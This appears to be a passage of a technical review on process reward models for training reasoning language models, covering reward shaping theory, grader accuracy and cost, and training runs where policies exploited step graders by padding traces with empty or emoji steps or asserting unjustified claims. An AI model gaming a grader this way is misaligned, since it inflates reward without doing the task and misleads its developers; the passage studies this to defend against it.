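| Trace | Potential at the start | After step 1 | After step 2 | At the end | Step rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.1, +0.1, −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Lucky | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | +0.3, +0.15, −0.95 | −0.5 |

The lucky trace earns extra reward at first but loses all of that extra at the end. Padding brings no lasting gain either, because a step that leaves the potential unchanged earns nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a policy may earn positive rewards on individual steps of a loop but cannot raise its total reward by repeating the loop.

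According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the potential does not have to be correct and may change during training. In tasks of finite length, however, it must be zero in every end state. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of reward based on state changes is guaranteed to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the original reward.

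Applications to language models do not always meet these conditions. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a model's score for the reasoning as the potential and sets it to zero at the question instead of at the end. The step rewards then add up to the score of the finished trace, which differs from trace to trace, so the cancellation argument does not apply. If this total is always smaller than the reward for a right answer, a right answer still earns more than a wrong one. But a policy could earn more reward on average by using a method that succeeds slightly less often and gets a higher score from the grader.

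The training algorithm can break the guarantee too. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards a tool call according to how it changes whether the model can answer correctly. The paper acknowledges that, with GRPO's normalisation, the theorem supports the design but does not guarantee the whole method. The guarantee also requires training to credit each step with later rewards as well as its own. If step 2 of the lucky trace received only its own +0.15, the later loss of 0.95 would not discourage it.

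Even when every condition holds, the theorem only describes which policy is best, and training may stop long before reaching it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task where an agent must reach a goal and avoid lava. The potential is negative and rises towards zero near the goal. Because it must also be zero when an episode ends, stepping into lava from halfway to the goal earns an immediate +0.5, while the best ordinary step earns at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task's own reward separates the two outcomes. An agent that has rarely reached the goal has seen little of that reward. Shaping rewards could similarly reward a model for giving up partway through a reasoning trace.

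Time limits cause another problem, because the last potential does not cancel if an episode is cut off before it reaches an end state. In the navigation task, which has a limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, discounting shrinks this remainder to about 4% of the potential. If a reasoning trace were cut off at its token limit with no discounting, the full potential would remain, unless the developer treats the cut-off as an end state.

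The protection also limits what a grader can achieve. Shaping may help a policy find right answers sooner, but it cannot make a sound trace more rewarding overall than a lucky one that reaches the same answer equally often. A developer who wants to discourage lucky traces has to use a reward that can change the best policy, which means the grader's errors can change it too.

### Learning from outcomes or from step labels

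Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain assumptions, learning from outcomes alone does not take vastly more data than learning from step rewards. This weakens one argument for accepting the risks of step rewards. They study offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of traces and cannot generate new ones. Step labels give a reward for each of the *H* steps in a trace, while outcome labels give only the total. Their method fits step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals, then trains a policy on these inferred rewards.

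When a learner infers step rewards from a trace's total, its errors can cancel. If it overrates one step by 0.3 and underrates the next by 0.3, the total still fits. Comparing traces can reveal such errors. If two traces share a first half and have totals of 0.7 and 0.4, the second half of the better trace must be worth 0.3 more. When many first halves lead to the same state and many second halves continue from it, large errors cannot cancel in every combination.

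The theorem bounds the error in the estimated reward of any policy π. Up to a constant factor, the error is at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of traces, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient *C* is the largest ratio of how often π takes a given step in a given state to how often the policy that produced the data did.

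Earlier analyses often depended on the same ratio for whole traces, which can be exponentially larger. If π is twice as likely as the earlier policy to take the preferred step at each of 20 independent points, the ratio is 2 for each step but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole trace. Jia and colleagues show that learning from outcomes, like learning from step labels, depends on the per-step ratio. In that sense, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder, although it may need more data by a factor of some power of *H*.

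The result assumes that the total reward is a sum of step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the data cover the steps the new policy will take. It is most useful when different traces pass through the same states. In a language model, the state includes all the text so far, so two traces that differ early on never reach the same state afterward. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that the ratio for steps then essentially becomes the ratio for whole traces. The theorem is still true in that case, but it is much less useful.

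Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, later measured the gap more exactly. They show that outcome learning needs on the order of *H*⁴/ε² traces to come within ε of the best policy, where *H* is the number of steps, and that this figure cannot be improved in general. The lower bound for step labels is *H*³/ε². For 20 steps, the outcome figure is about 20 times that lower bound, ignoring constants.

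The gap can be much larger when an attempt succeeds only if every step does. Ren and Xie construct such problems with *H* steps, in which outcome learning needs at least 2^(*H*−2) traces to come within 1/8 of the best success rate. For 20 steps, that is about 262,000 traces. Nearly all the traces in the data fail, so their outcomes provide almost no information. Mathematics is similar, since one wrong step often ruins the answer. A pretrained model that already solves a problem one time in sixteen has a much easier task, because its successes show which complete sequences of steps work.

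Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that can try new actions. When data coverage is good, outcome rewards are again almost as useful as step rewards, with a gap of about a factor of *H*. But they also construct two-step problems in which the number of samples needed to learn from outcome rewards grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward function, while the number needed to learn from step rewards grows only quadratically.

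These results do not settle practical efficiency. They count traces, not computing time, and a factor of 20 could decide whether a developer can afford a training run. GRPO also assigns uniform credit, whereas the method in the theorem infers step rewards. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from such algorithmic limitations. The comparison also assumes that the step labels are correct. If the grader makes systematic errors, step labels would offer a saving only if their benefit outweighed the harm from those errors.

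Jia and colleagues also examine the popular method of scoring steps by sampling continuations, which *Segment Policy Optimization* uses. The score can be the chance of success after the step, or the advantage, which is the change in that chance. They prove that a policy that maximises its total advantage, measured against any fixed policy, is also the best at the task. Maximising the sum of success chances can give a worse policy, and in one problem they construct, that policy scores at least 1/3 below the best on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a padding step that leaves the chance of success at 0.9 adds 0.9 to the sum of chances but nothing to the sum of advantages. The guarantee for advantages weakens as the estimates get worse, and the possible loss grows with the number of steps.

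### Overoptimisation curves

In the GPT-3 era, Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements of what happens when a policy keeps optimising an imperfect grader. In place of human judgement, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. It compared pairs of responses to instructions, and smaller proxy models learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to optimise a proxy's score and tracked how the gold model scored it.

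The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-*n* selection and for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and the method. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1, and the whole gain has disappeared at about 2.7 times that distance.

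Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary responses that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. They also found that a penalty on drift acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

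*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their results. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues added the role of the grader's training data. If *M* is the number of comparisons it learned from and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

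$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

More optimisation therefore helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*, and after that the developer needs a better-trained grader. Because of the logarithm, even a small improvement takes many more comparisons. √(log *M*) rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the smallest and largest amounts that Aouad and colleagues tested. When they randomly reversed about a third of the comparison labels, the gain followed nearly the same pattern, with a slightly looser fit. This supports the view that random errors mainly slow learning.

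Both sets of experiments scored whole responses, and the study by Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted finished responses instead of training a policy. It is reasonable to expect the same rise and fall with step graders, but the constants and the position of the peak are unlikely to be the same.

### Can perfect step scores be unsafe?

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *PRPO*: "Even perfectly estimated process rewards are unsafe when used alone with relative advantages." A relative advantage is a step's score minus the average score. They hypothesise that training collapses when the early part of a trace scores below average and a later token scores above it. For example, if the first ten tokens have an average advantage of −0.1 and the next has +0.5, the total penalty of 1 exceeds the gain of 0.5. The policy should then become less likely to reach the later token,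 and its traces should become shorter.

Ding, Lv and colleagues call their proof incomplete because it does not specify how the grader's scores are distributed. It has a more basic weakness, which is that a negative advantage does not by itself make a step less common. As in the example of the mistaken reviewer, what matters is how the step compares with its alternatives. Suppose the policy can continue in two ways, scored 0.3 and 0.2, and the average score is 0.5. The advantages are −0.2 and −0.3, both negative. With *p* as the probability of the better option, the formula from that example gives an average push towards it of

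$$p(1-p)\,[-0.2-(-0.3)] = 0.1\,p(1-p)$$

This is positive, so the better option becomes more common. With only a few rollouts, negative advantages can still shift probability towards options that the policy did not sample, including ending the trace early. That could destabilise a run, but the problem comes from limited sampling and large updates, and the hypothesis does not establish that it leads to collapse.

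Whether the claim is true depends on what the scores measure. If they measure correctness, perfect scores can mislead, as the empty sentence in trace C illustrates. A difficult but necessary step may also deserve a lower score than a restatement of the problem. But if the scores are perfect estimates of the current policy's chance of success after each step, and each step receives credit only for its own score, then training moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as the answer reward would. This follows from the policy gradient theorem, a standard result. The failure that Jia and colleagues found arises when training sums these chances along the trace.

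In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone, and its responses became shorter and eventually turned into meaningless strings. The scores came from a learned process reward model and were not perfect, so the collapse could equally have come from a grader that overrates short text.

Their remedy normalises the step scores with a fixed mean and standard deviation, instead of values calculated from each group of rollouts, and adds the answer's advantage to every token. On 500 MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 64.4% with this method and 61.2% with GRPO, a difference of 16 problems. When the researchers calculated the normalisation from the rollouts instead, accuracy rose at first and then fell to nearly zero from the sixth epoch (pass through the training data), even though training still rewarded correct answers.

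How the reasoning was divided into segments mattered even more. The main method starts a new segment where the model was most uncertain about the next token. With the same grader, accuracy was 29.8% for segments of equal length and 2.4% for random boundaries. Ding, Lv and colleagues suggest that badly placed boundaries mix right and wrong reasoning in one segment, so any score either reinforces the wrong reasoning or penalises the right reasoning. This suggests that inaccurate credit is a cause of collapse, which is a different problem from perfect scores being unsafe.

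Adding the answer's advantage also protects the policy only on problems where some rollouts are right and others wrong. On the other problems, the policy again learns only from the grader, apart from a length penalty.

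## How accurately reasoning steps can be graded, and at what cost

A grader is only useful in training if its step grades are accurate enough to learn from and cheap enough to produce in large numbers. Researchers get these grades from people, from how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step, or from a language model that judges the step. They mostly use the first two kinds to train a process reward model, which then grades new traces.

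### Labels from people

The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI gathered for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Labellers marked each step of a model's solution to a MATH problem as positive, negative or, if ambiguous, neutral. OpenAI collected about 1.09 million labels on 101,599 solutions, and kept about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions after removing quality-control items and steps that labellers could not complete. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with OpenAI's own labels at least 75% of the time.

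Most of the labels cover wrong solutions by design. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) explains that the current grader ranked many solutions to each problem, and labellers mainly saw the wrong ones it ranked highest. This directed their effort to the mistakes the grader was missing.

Even experts often disagree about where a solution to a harder mathematics problem first goes wrong. To build *ProcessBench*, a test for graders, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level training to find the first error in each solution. Three experts read each one, and up to two more joined until three agreed. Although the experts had reference solutions, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. Among the remaining flawed solutions to the hardest problems, the first three experts had agreed on only 48%.

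*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) reports that labeling 1,860 steps in 200 olympiad-level solutions took over 500 hours of human work, including several rounds of review. That is about 16 minutes per step and 2.5 hours per solution. One training step of R1-Zero used 512 rollouts, which would take about 1,280 hours to grade at that rate. People can label training sets and tests, but grading the rollouts during training would take them too long.

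### Labels from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd (2023) replaces the labellers with the kind of sampling used in *Segment Policy Optimization*, and labels each step by how many continuations from it reach the known answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team used this approach with eight continuations per step in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Their "soft" label is the share of continuations that succeed, and their "hard" label counts a step as right if at least one does.

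*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem that asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The answer is 40, since 10101 = 3 × 7 × 13 × 37. The reasoning trace treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37, and so ends with 484. The counts below are invented to illustrate what might happen if the continuations came from a careful model that often checks its factors, or from a careless one that rarely does.

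| Step | Valid? | Careful model: successes out of 8 | Hard label | Careless model: successes out of 8 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10101 = 3 × 3367 | Yes | 7 | Right | 1 | Right |
| 3367 = 7 × 481 | Yes | 7 | Right | 0 | Wrong |
| 481 is prime | No | 2 | Right | 0 | Wrong |
| 3 + 481 = 484 | No | 0 | Wrong | 0 | Wrong |

The careful model produces a false positive because two of its continuations factor 481 as 13 × 37 and reach the right answer, so the false claim counts as a correct step. The careless model produces a false negative at step 2, where the division is correct but every continuation then assumes that 481 is prime. Both models continue from the same steps, so the labels depend partly on which model wrote the continuations.

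Sampling more continuations does not solve this. If each continuation succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a step gets the hard label "right" is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

When *p* is 0.1, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 57%, whether the step is a valid step in a hard problem or a mistake that the model corrects one time in ten. With 64 continuations, the chance rises to 99.9% in both cases. Requiring more successes would reject more mistakes, but also more valid steps. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, their graders got worse, and the best rule was to call a step wrong only if all eight continuations failed.

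Graders trained on such labels learn the same errors. On the 10101 problem, Xie and colleagues found that a grader trained on continuation labels gave the step about 481 a score of 88.9 out of 100. On a subtraction problem in base 3, the same grader gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23. They also found that hard labels agreed with human labels from PRM800K on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Agreement was slightly lower with a general-purpose model of 32 billion parameters than with a mathematics model of 1.5 billion.

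To reduce false positives, Xie and colleagues had a language model check whether each successful continuation had explicitly corrected the step being graded. If so, the continuation no longer counted as a success for that step. Agreement with human labels rose, but only to 71.0% at best. They then trained a grader on the corrected labels and repeatedly replaced any label that differed sharply from the grader's score. The final grader scored the 481 step at 35.8 and the base-3 conversion at 89.1. This second stage relies on the grader's score being right where it differs from the label, which is more plausible when label errors are scattered than when they are systematic.

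Agreement can be higher in other settings, such as writing tests that reveal software bugs. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers reviewed 450 step labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. They were checking existing labels, which tends to produce more agreement than grading from scratch.

Whether these mismatches are errors depends on what the grade should measure. A grade of 2 out of 8 for "481 is prime" is a reasonable estimate of the careful model's chance of success. It becomes an error when the developer treats it as a judgement that the step is correct, which is how most process reward models use such labels.

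### Judgements from a language model

A language model can also judge steps directly. It may score each step immediately, as most process reward models do, or write out its own reasoning first. In Xiong, Zhao and colleagues' *STEPWISER* (2025), a judge model is given the problem, the earlier reasoning and one new segment, which it analyses and then labels positive or negative. The researchers trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever its judgement matched a label based on 16 continuations.

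The most effective labels depended on whether a segment raised or lowered the chance of success, rather than on whether any continuation succeeded. This reduces one kind of false positive, because a mistake that cuts the chance of success from 90% to 25% counts as bad even if the model sometimes recovers. But the judge still learns from continuations, so training can reward it for reproducing their errors.

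A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, offers a stricter source of labels. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write each step of a proof twice, in ordinary prose and in the formal language Lean. Lean checked the formal steps, and the results became labels for the prose. A second model call filtered out failures that concerned only the formal code. This produced 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs without human labelling.

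These labels are noisy too, because a prose step can be sound even when its formal version fails. Claude Opus 5 audited flagged steps from the two most common kinds of mathematical error and, for each kind, judged 13 of 30 to be sound. The method also needs proofs that a model can write in Lean, so it does not apply directly to loose exploratory reasoning.

### The cost of grading every step

An answer check produces one grade per trace and usually takes negligible computation. Step grading produces a grade for every step. Xiong and colleagues found that traces from most open reasoning models break into more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each when a program splits them at blank lines. A training step with 512 such traces would need 512 grades if only the answers were checked, and more than 76,800 if every reasoning step were graded.

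The table shows estimates of how much text a grader must generate for one trace of 150 steps and 4,500 tokens. The continuation estimate assumes that each continuation is as long as the rest of the original trace, which on average is half the length of the full trace.

| Way of grading | Grades per trace | Tokens generated to grade one trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 1 | None |
| Process reward model without reasoning | 150 | None, but it reads all 4,500 |
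| Model judge whose reasoning is 3–4 times as long as the trace | 150 | 13,500–18,000 |
| Eight continuations per step | 150 | About 2.7 million |

The last method takes so much computation that developers usually apply it once, to create training data. Xiong and colleagues needed about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs to label segments for their 7-billion-parameter model, even though their solutions averaged only about seven segments. Training the judge took another five days. They did not try long reasoning traces because of the computation required.

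A reviewer that reasons about every rollout adds computation throughout training. The commenter who warned Dietz that *Deliberative Credit Assignment* could make reasoning performative also raised this objection. In the commenter's experience with 7-billion-parameter models, generating the rollouts already takes more than 90% of training time. A careful reviewer would have to be at least as large as the student model and would need reasoning three to four times as long as the student's answer. Most of the compute would then go to criticism, whereas GRPO uses nearly all of it for new attempts.

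If compute is proportional to length, a reviewer of this kind would use 75–80% of the generation budget. The commenter assumed that compute grows roughly with the square of length, which would raise the share to 90–94%, but this probably overstates the growth for traces of a few thousand tokens. The basic estimate is plausible because, as *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) observes, a judge's reasoning tends to follow the solution step by step. Dietz replied that people also spend hours reflecting on their experiences, and that slower, more deliberate learning becomes worthwhile once simple rewards stop improving results. An experiment to settle this would have to give both methods the same total compute.

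In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), commercial models checked 2,586 criteria about the work of AI agents. The total cost ranged from $7.80 for GPT-5.6 Luna to $414.70 for Claude Fable 5.1, or about 0.3 to 16 cents per criterion. At those rates, 76,800 step grades would cost about $230 to $12,300 for each training step. The real cost should be lower, because reasoning steps are shorter than agent records and one call can grade many of them, but a training run can repeat this cost thousands of times.

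### Scores on fixed solutions

Most tests of graders use a fixed set of solutions with human labels. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. A grader must find the first error or report that there is none. If *a* is its accuracy on flawed solutions and *b* its accuracy on sound ones, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

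A grader that accepts everything scores zero. The human labels also show that flawed reasoning behind right answers becomes more common as problems get harder. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers to grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those to problems in Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

Zhang and colleagues compared sources of labels by training graders from the same 7-billion-parameter model and testing them on ProcessBench. They also measured how often each grader picked a right answer from eight solutions.

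| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Right answers in best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judgements by a 72-billion-parameter model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

The grader trained on human labels was by far the best at grading steps and used the least data, but it had no advantage in choosing answers. All four graders did worse than taking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time. Best-of-8 selection rewards a grader for accepting a right answer with bad reasoning, so it can make a poor grader of reasoning look good. On the ProcessBench solutions that combine a right answer with a flawed step, the grader trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2%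 for the one trained on human labels.

The Qwen team then kept only the solutions where continuations and the model judge agreed on the location of the first error. The two methods make different mistakes, so requiring agreement removes many of them. This left about 40% of the data, and a grader trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team's released graders, trained on more data with the same filter, scored 73.5 at 7 billion parameters and 78.3 at 72 billion.

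Letting the grader reason before it judges also helps, at least for larger models. Xiong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train judges with and without reasoning. Their 7-billion-parameter judge scored 60.5 with reasoning and 47.9 without it, while the 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored 36.2 and 34.3. Taking a majority vote of eight judgements added only about two points.

By 2025, ProcessBench scores poorly predicted how well a grader would do on harder problems. Pandit and colleagues collected solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Human annotators marked a step wrong if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake. On finding the first error, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter grader scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on these solutions, well below the 50 that Pandit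 and colleagues take as random guessing. GPT-5 scored 69.7, the highest of the 29 graders tested.

Weak graders failed mainly by accepting nearly every step. In one case, Gemini proved an equation at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere, and a 36-billion-parameter grader accepted the step. More reasoning helped here too, raising gpt-oss-120B's score on individual steps from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Pandit and colleagues tried to get the same benefit for a smaller model by combining many quick judgements, but this brought almost no improvement. Accurate grading therefore seems to require longer reasoning, which uses more compute.

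In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested newer models on these benchmarks and on 200 held-out proofs from their own dataset. The Hard2Verify column gives accuracy on whole solutions, averaged over sound and flawed ones. The last column gives the share of proofs in which the grader labelled every step correctly.

| Grader | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | Held-out LeanPRM proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
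| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 75.3 |
| 4-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 60.3 |
| 4-billion-parameter model trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

Newer models have not clearly improved on older ones by these measures. OpenAI's o1-mini had already scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in the Qwen team's tests, and GPT-5 had scored 89.7 on the Hard2Verify measure. This suggests that these benchmarks can no longer separate the best graders. It doesn't show that graders have stopped improving, because the prompts differed and part of the remaining gap may come from disputed labels.

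The small model trained on PRM800K matches the large models on ProcessBench but falls far behind them on proofs. When choosing among 16 proofs of olympiad problems, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. It accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only about 30% were correct. The model trained on LeanPRM picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, a small improvement.

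When run once each on the 200 held-out proofs, the four commercial models all mislabelled the same 26. If their errors were independent, they would share fewer than one on average. Some of the 26 depend on labelling conventions. In one proof, every step is acceptable but the argument stops before reaching its conclusion, and the dataset counts the last step as wrong. Others may be due to errors in the dataset's labels. Where the models really were wrong, a panel of them would not catch the mistake.

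Graders do better on easier problems when they have a reference solution. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the correct derivation and answer for each problem. On 200 solutions from the two easier parts of ProcessBench, the model located 85 of 100 errors exactly and accepted 97 of 100 sound solutions. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests graders on advanced proofs and requires the right reason for each verdict as well as the right verdict. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1. Scores based on verdicts alone were substantially higher, so graders often reject a flawed proof without identifying what is wrong with it.

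### Guesses, dead ends and corrections

These tests mostly use finished solutions, which average between five and nine steps in ProcessBench. A reasoning model's chain of thought is much longer and less orderly. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), a small model's traces averaged 7,148 tokens and 24 backtracks, in which the model reconsidered or retracted something.

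The more steps a trace has, the more likely a grader is to wrongly reject at least one of them. A grader that rejects 1% of valid steps at random will reject at least one step in 78% of 150-step traces in which every step is valid.

Backtracking raises the harder problem of what a grade should mean. Suppose a model factoring 10101 writes "481 looks prime", then tries 13, finds that 13 × 37 = 481 and reaches the right answer. The first step is false, but it prompted the check that solved the problem. ProcessBench's scheme would mark the first step as the error and ignore the rest. LeanPRM's would mark every later step as wrong, including the correction. VersaPRM lets a step that corrects an earlier mistake count as good. A developer who applied either of the first two schemes to private reasoning could teach the model not to voice guesses, or not to correct them.

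Rewarding every correction would also be a mistake. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 traces by the model Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. Traces with isolated early corrections often still reached the right answer, while wrong traces more often had serious backtracks that kept occurring and clustered late. A grader given only the trace so far may therefore be unable to determine whether a backtrack is useful.

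Judges disagree most about the usefulness of intermediate reasoning. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to answer questions with a search engine, compared one model's step labels with those of a frontier model. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judges had to decide whether a thought added new useful information. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the sample, so the last figure is imprecise, but the drop is large.

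It is also unclear where a step begins and ends. Splitting at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that explains it, leaving the judge with a fragment. Xiong and colleagues taught their models to mark segments that each serve a single purpose. This cut the larger model's average from 9.9 to 6.8 segments per solution without reducing accuracy. They expect this to help more with long traces, but did not test it. A segment that contains both a wrong guess and its correction is easier to judge fairly, but both then share a single grade.

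### When the policy learns from the grader

The solutions in these tests come from models that were not trained to satisfy the grader being tested. The scores therefore measure the grader's accuracy on ordinary text, and they do not separate random grading mistakes from systematic ones that training would amplify. The 15 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 failed to locate the error exactly could be either kind of mistake.

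A policy could learn to exploit graders' known failures. Graders on Hard2Verify tended to accept inadequately justified claims, so a policy could earn more reward by asserting a difficult step than by trying to prove it and making a visible mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. A developer who uses copies of one model as both policy and grader could face the same weakness.

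Researchers can look for such weaknesses before or during training. They can alter solutions slightly and see whether the scores change, or train a second grader to check the first, as DeepSeek did. But a fixed set of altered solutions reveals only weaknesses that someone thought to test for. A more direct test is to train a policy on the grader's scores, then evaluate its output with human reviewers or an independent check.

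## Training experiments where the grader's score was used directly

Three studies describe in detail training that used a process grader's scores directly as reward. In each, training on the raw scores raised the reward, but the policy solved fewer problems than before, or almost none. Much of the damage came from the rule that turned scores into a reward, and would have occurred even with a grader that made few mistakes.

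### Step scores on top of the answer reward

Gao and colleagues gave the first detailed account in October 2024. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters. A right answer earned 5 points, and a process reward model gave each step up to 1 point. This grader started from the same model and was trained on hard labels, based on eight continuations per step, that let many mistakes through.

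| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% |
| Right answers and normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.7% |
| Right answers and normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.4% |
| Right answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

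Training on raw step scores reduced accuracy to less than half its starting value within one epoch, despite a drift penalty. Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the decline. As accuracy fell, the solutions grew longer and included more steps.

One problem asked for the tenth term of a number sequence. The trained model opened with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then wrote steps of a single word or an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole trace earned 146.42 points, about 29 times the value of a right answer.

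The grader gave the empty steps low scores, but at 0.15 points each, 34 of them added up to more than the score for a right answer. A more accurate grader would have slowed this down but not removed the incentive to add empty steps, unless it scored every one of them at exactly zero.

Gao and colleagues also tested two common defences against padding. They took a correct solution and added nonsense steps at the end, repeated a middle step, or repeated the last sentence. With a length penalty, the padded version still received more reward than the original in all three cases. Dividing the scores by the number of steps failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough.

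Their own remedies, called Clip and Delta, limit how much a trace can earn. Let *r*ₖ be the grader's score for step *k* of a trace with *K* steps. Clip is the capped sum from the theory section, with a threshold η:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

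The last step gets no reward from the grader because the answer check already covers it. Every score except the first cancels in the total, as in potential-based shaping. The table shows both rules applied to a trace of five steps scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, and then to the same trace with ten empty steps added, each scored 0.15.

| Trace | Raw sum | Clip with η = 0.9 | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
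| Five steps | 4.78 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Five steps and ten empty ones | 6.28 | −7.5 | 0.98 |

Delta also changes the credit for individual steps. The rewards from step *k* to the end add up to *r*ₖ, so each step receives credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps. Padding no longer raises the total, though the grader's scores can still influence which step the policy writes next. A right answer is worth 5 points, so if an empty step scores 0.97 and a useful one 0.94, training favours the empty step unless it lowers the chance of a right answer by more than 0.6 percentage points.

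Gao and colleagues then trained six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using Clip and Delta together. When the models always chose the most likely next token, their accuracy on MATH was on average 0.4 points higher than with answer rewards alone, though one model did slightly worse. When the models sampled tokens at random, the average gain was 1.2 points. The two remedies therefore stopped the step scores from doing damage, but the scores contributed little. Gao and colleagues do not report how much results varied between repeated runs, so gains this small are hard to interpret.

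### Scoring a trace by its worst step

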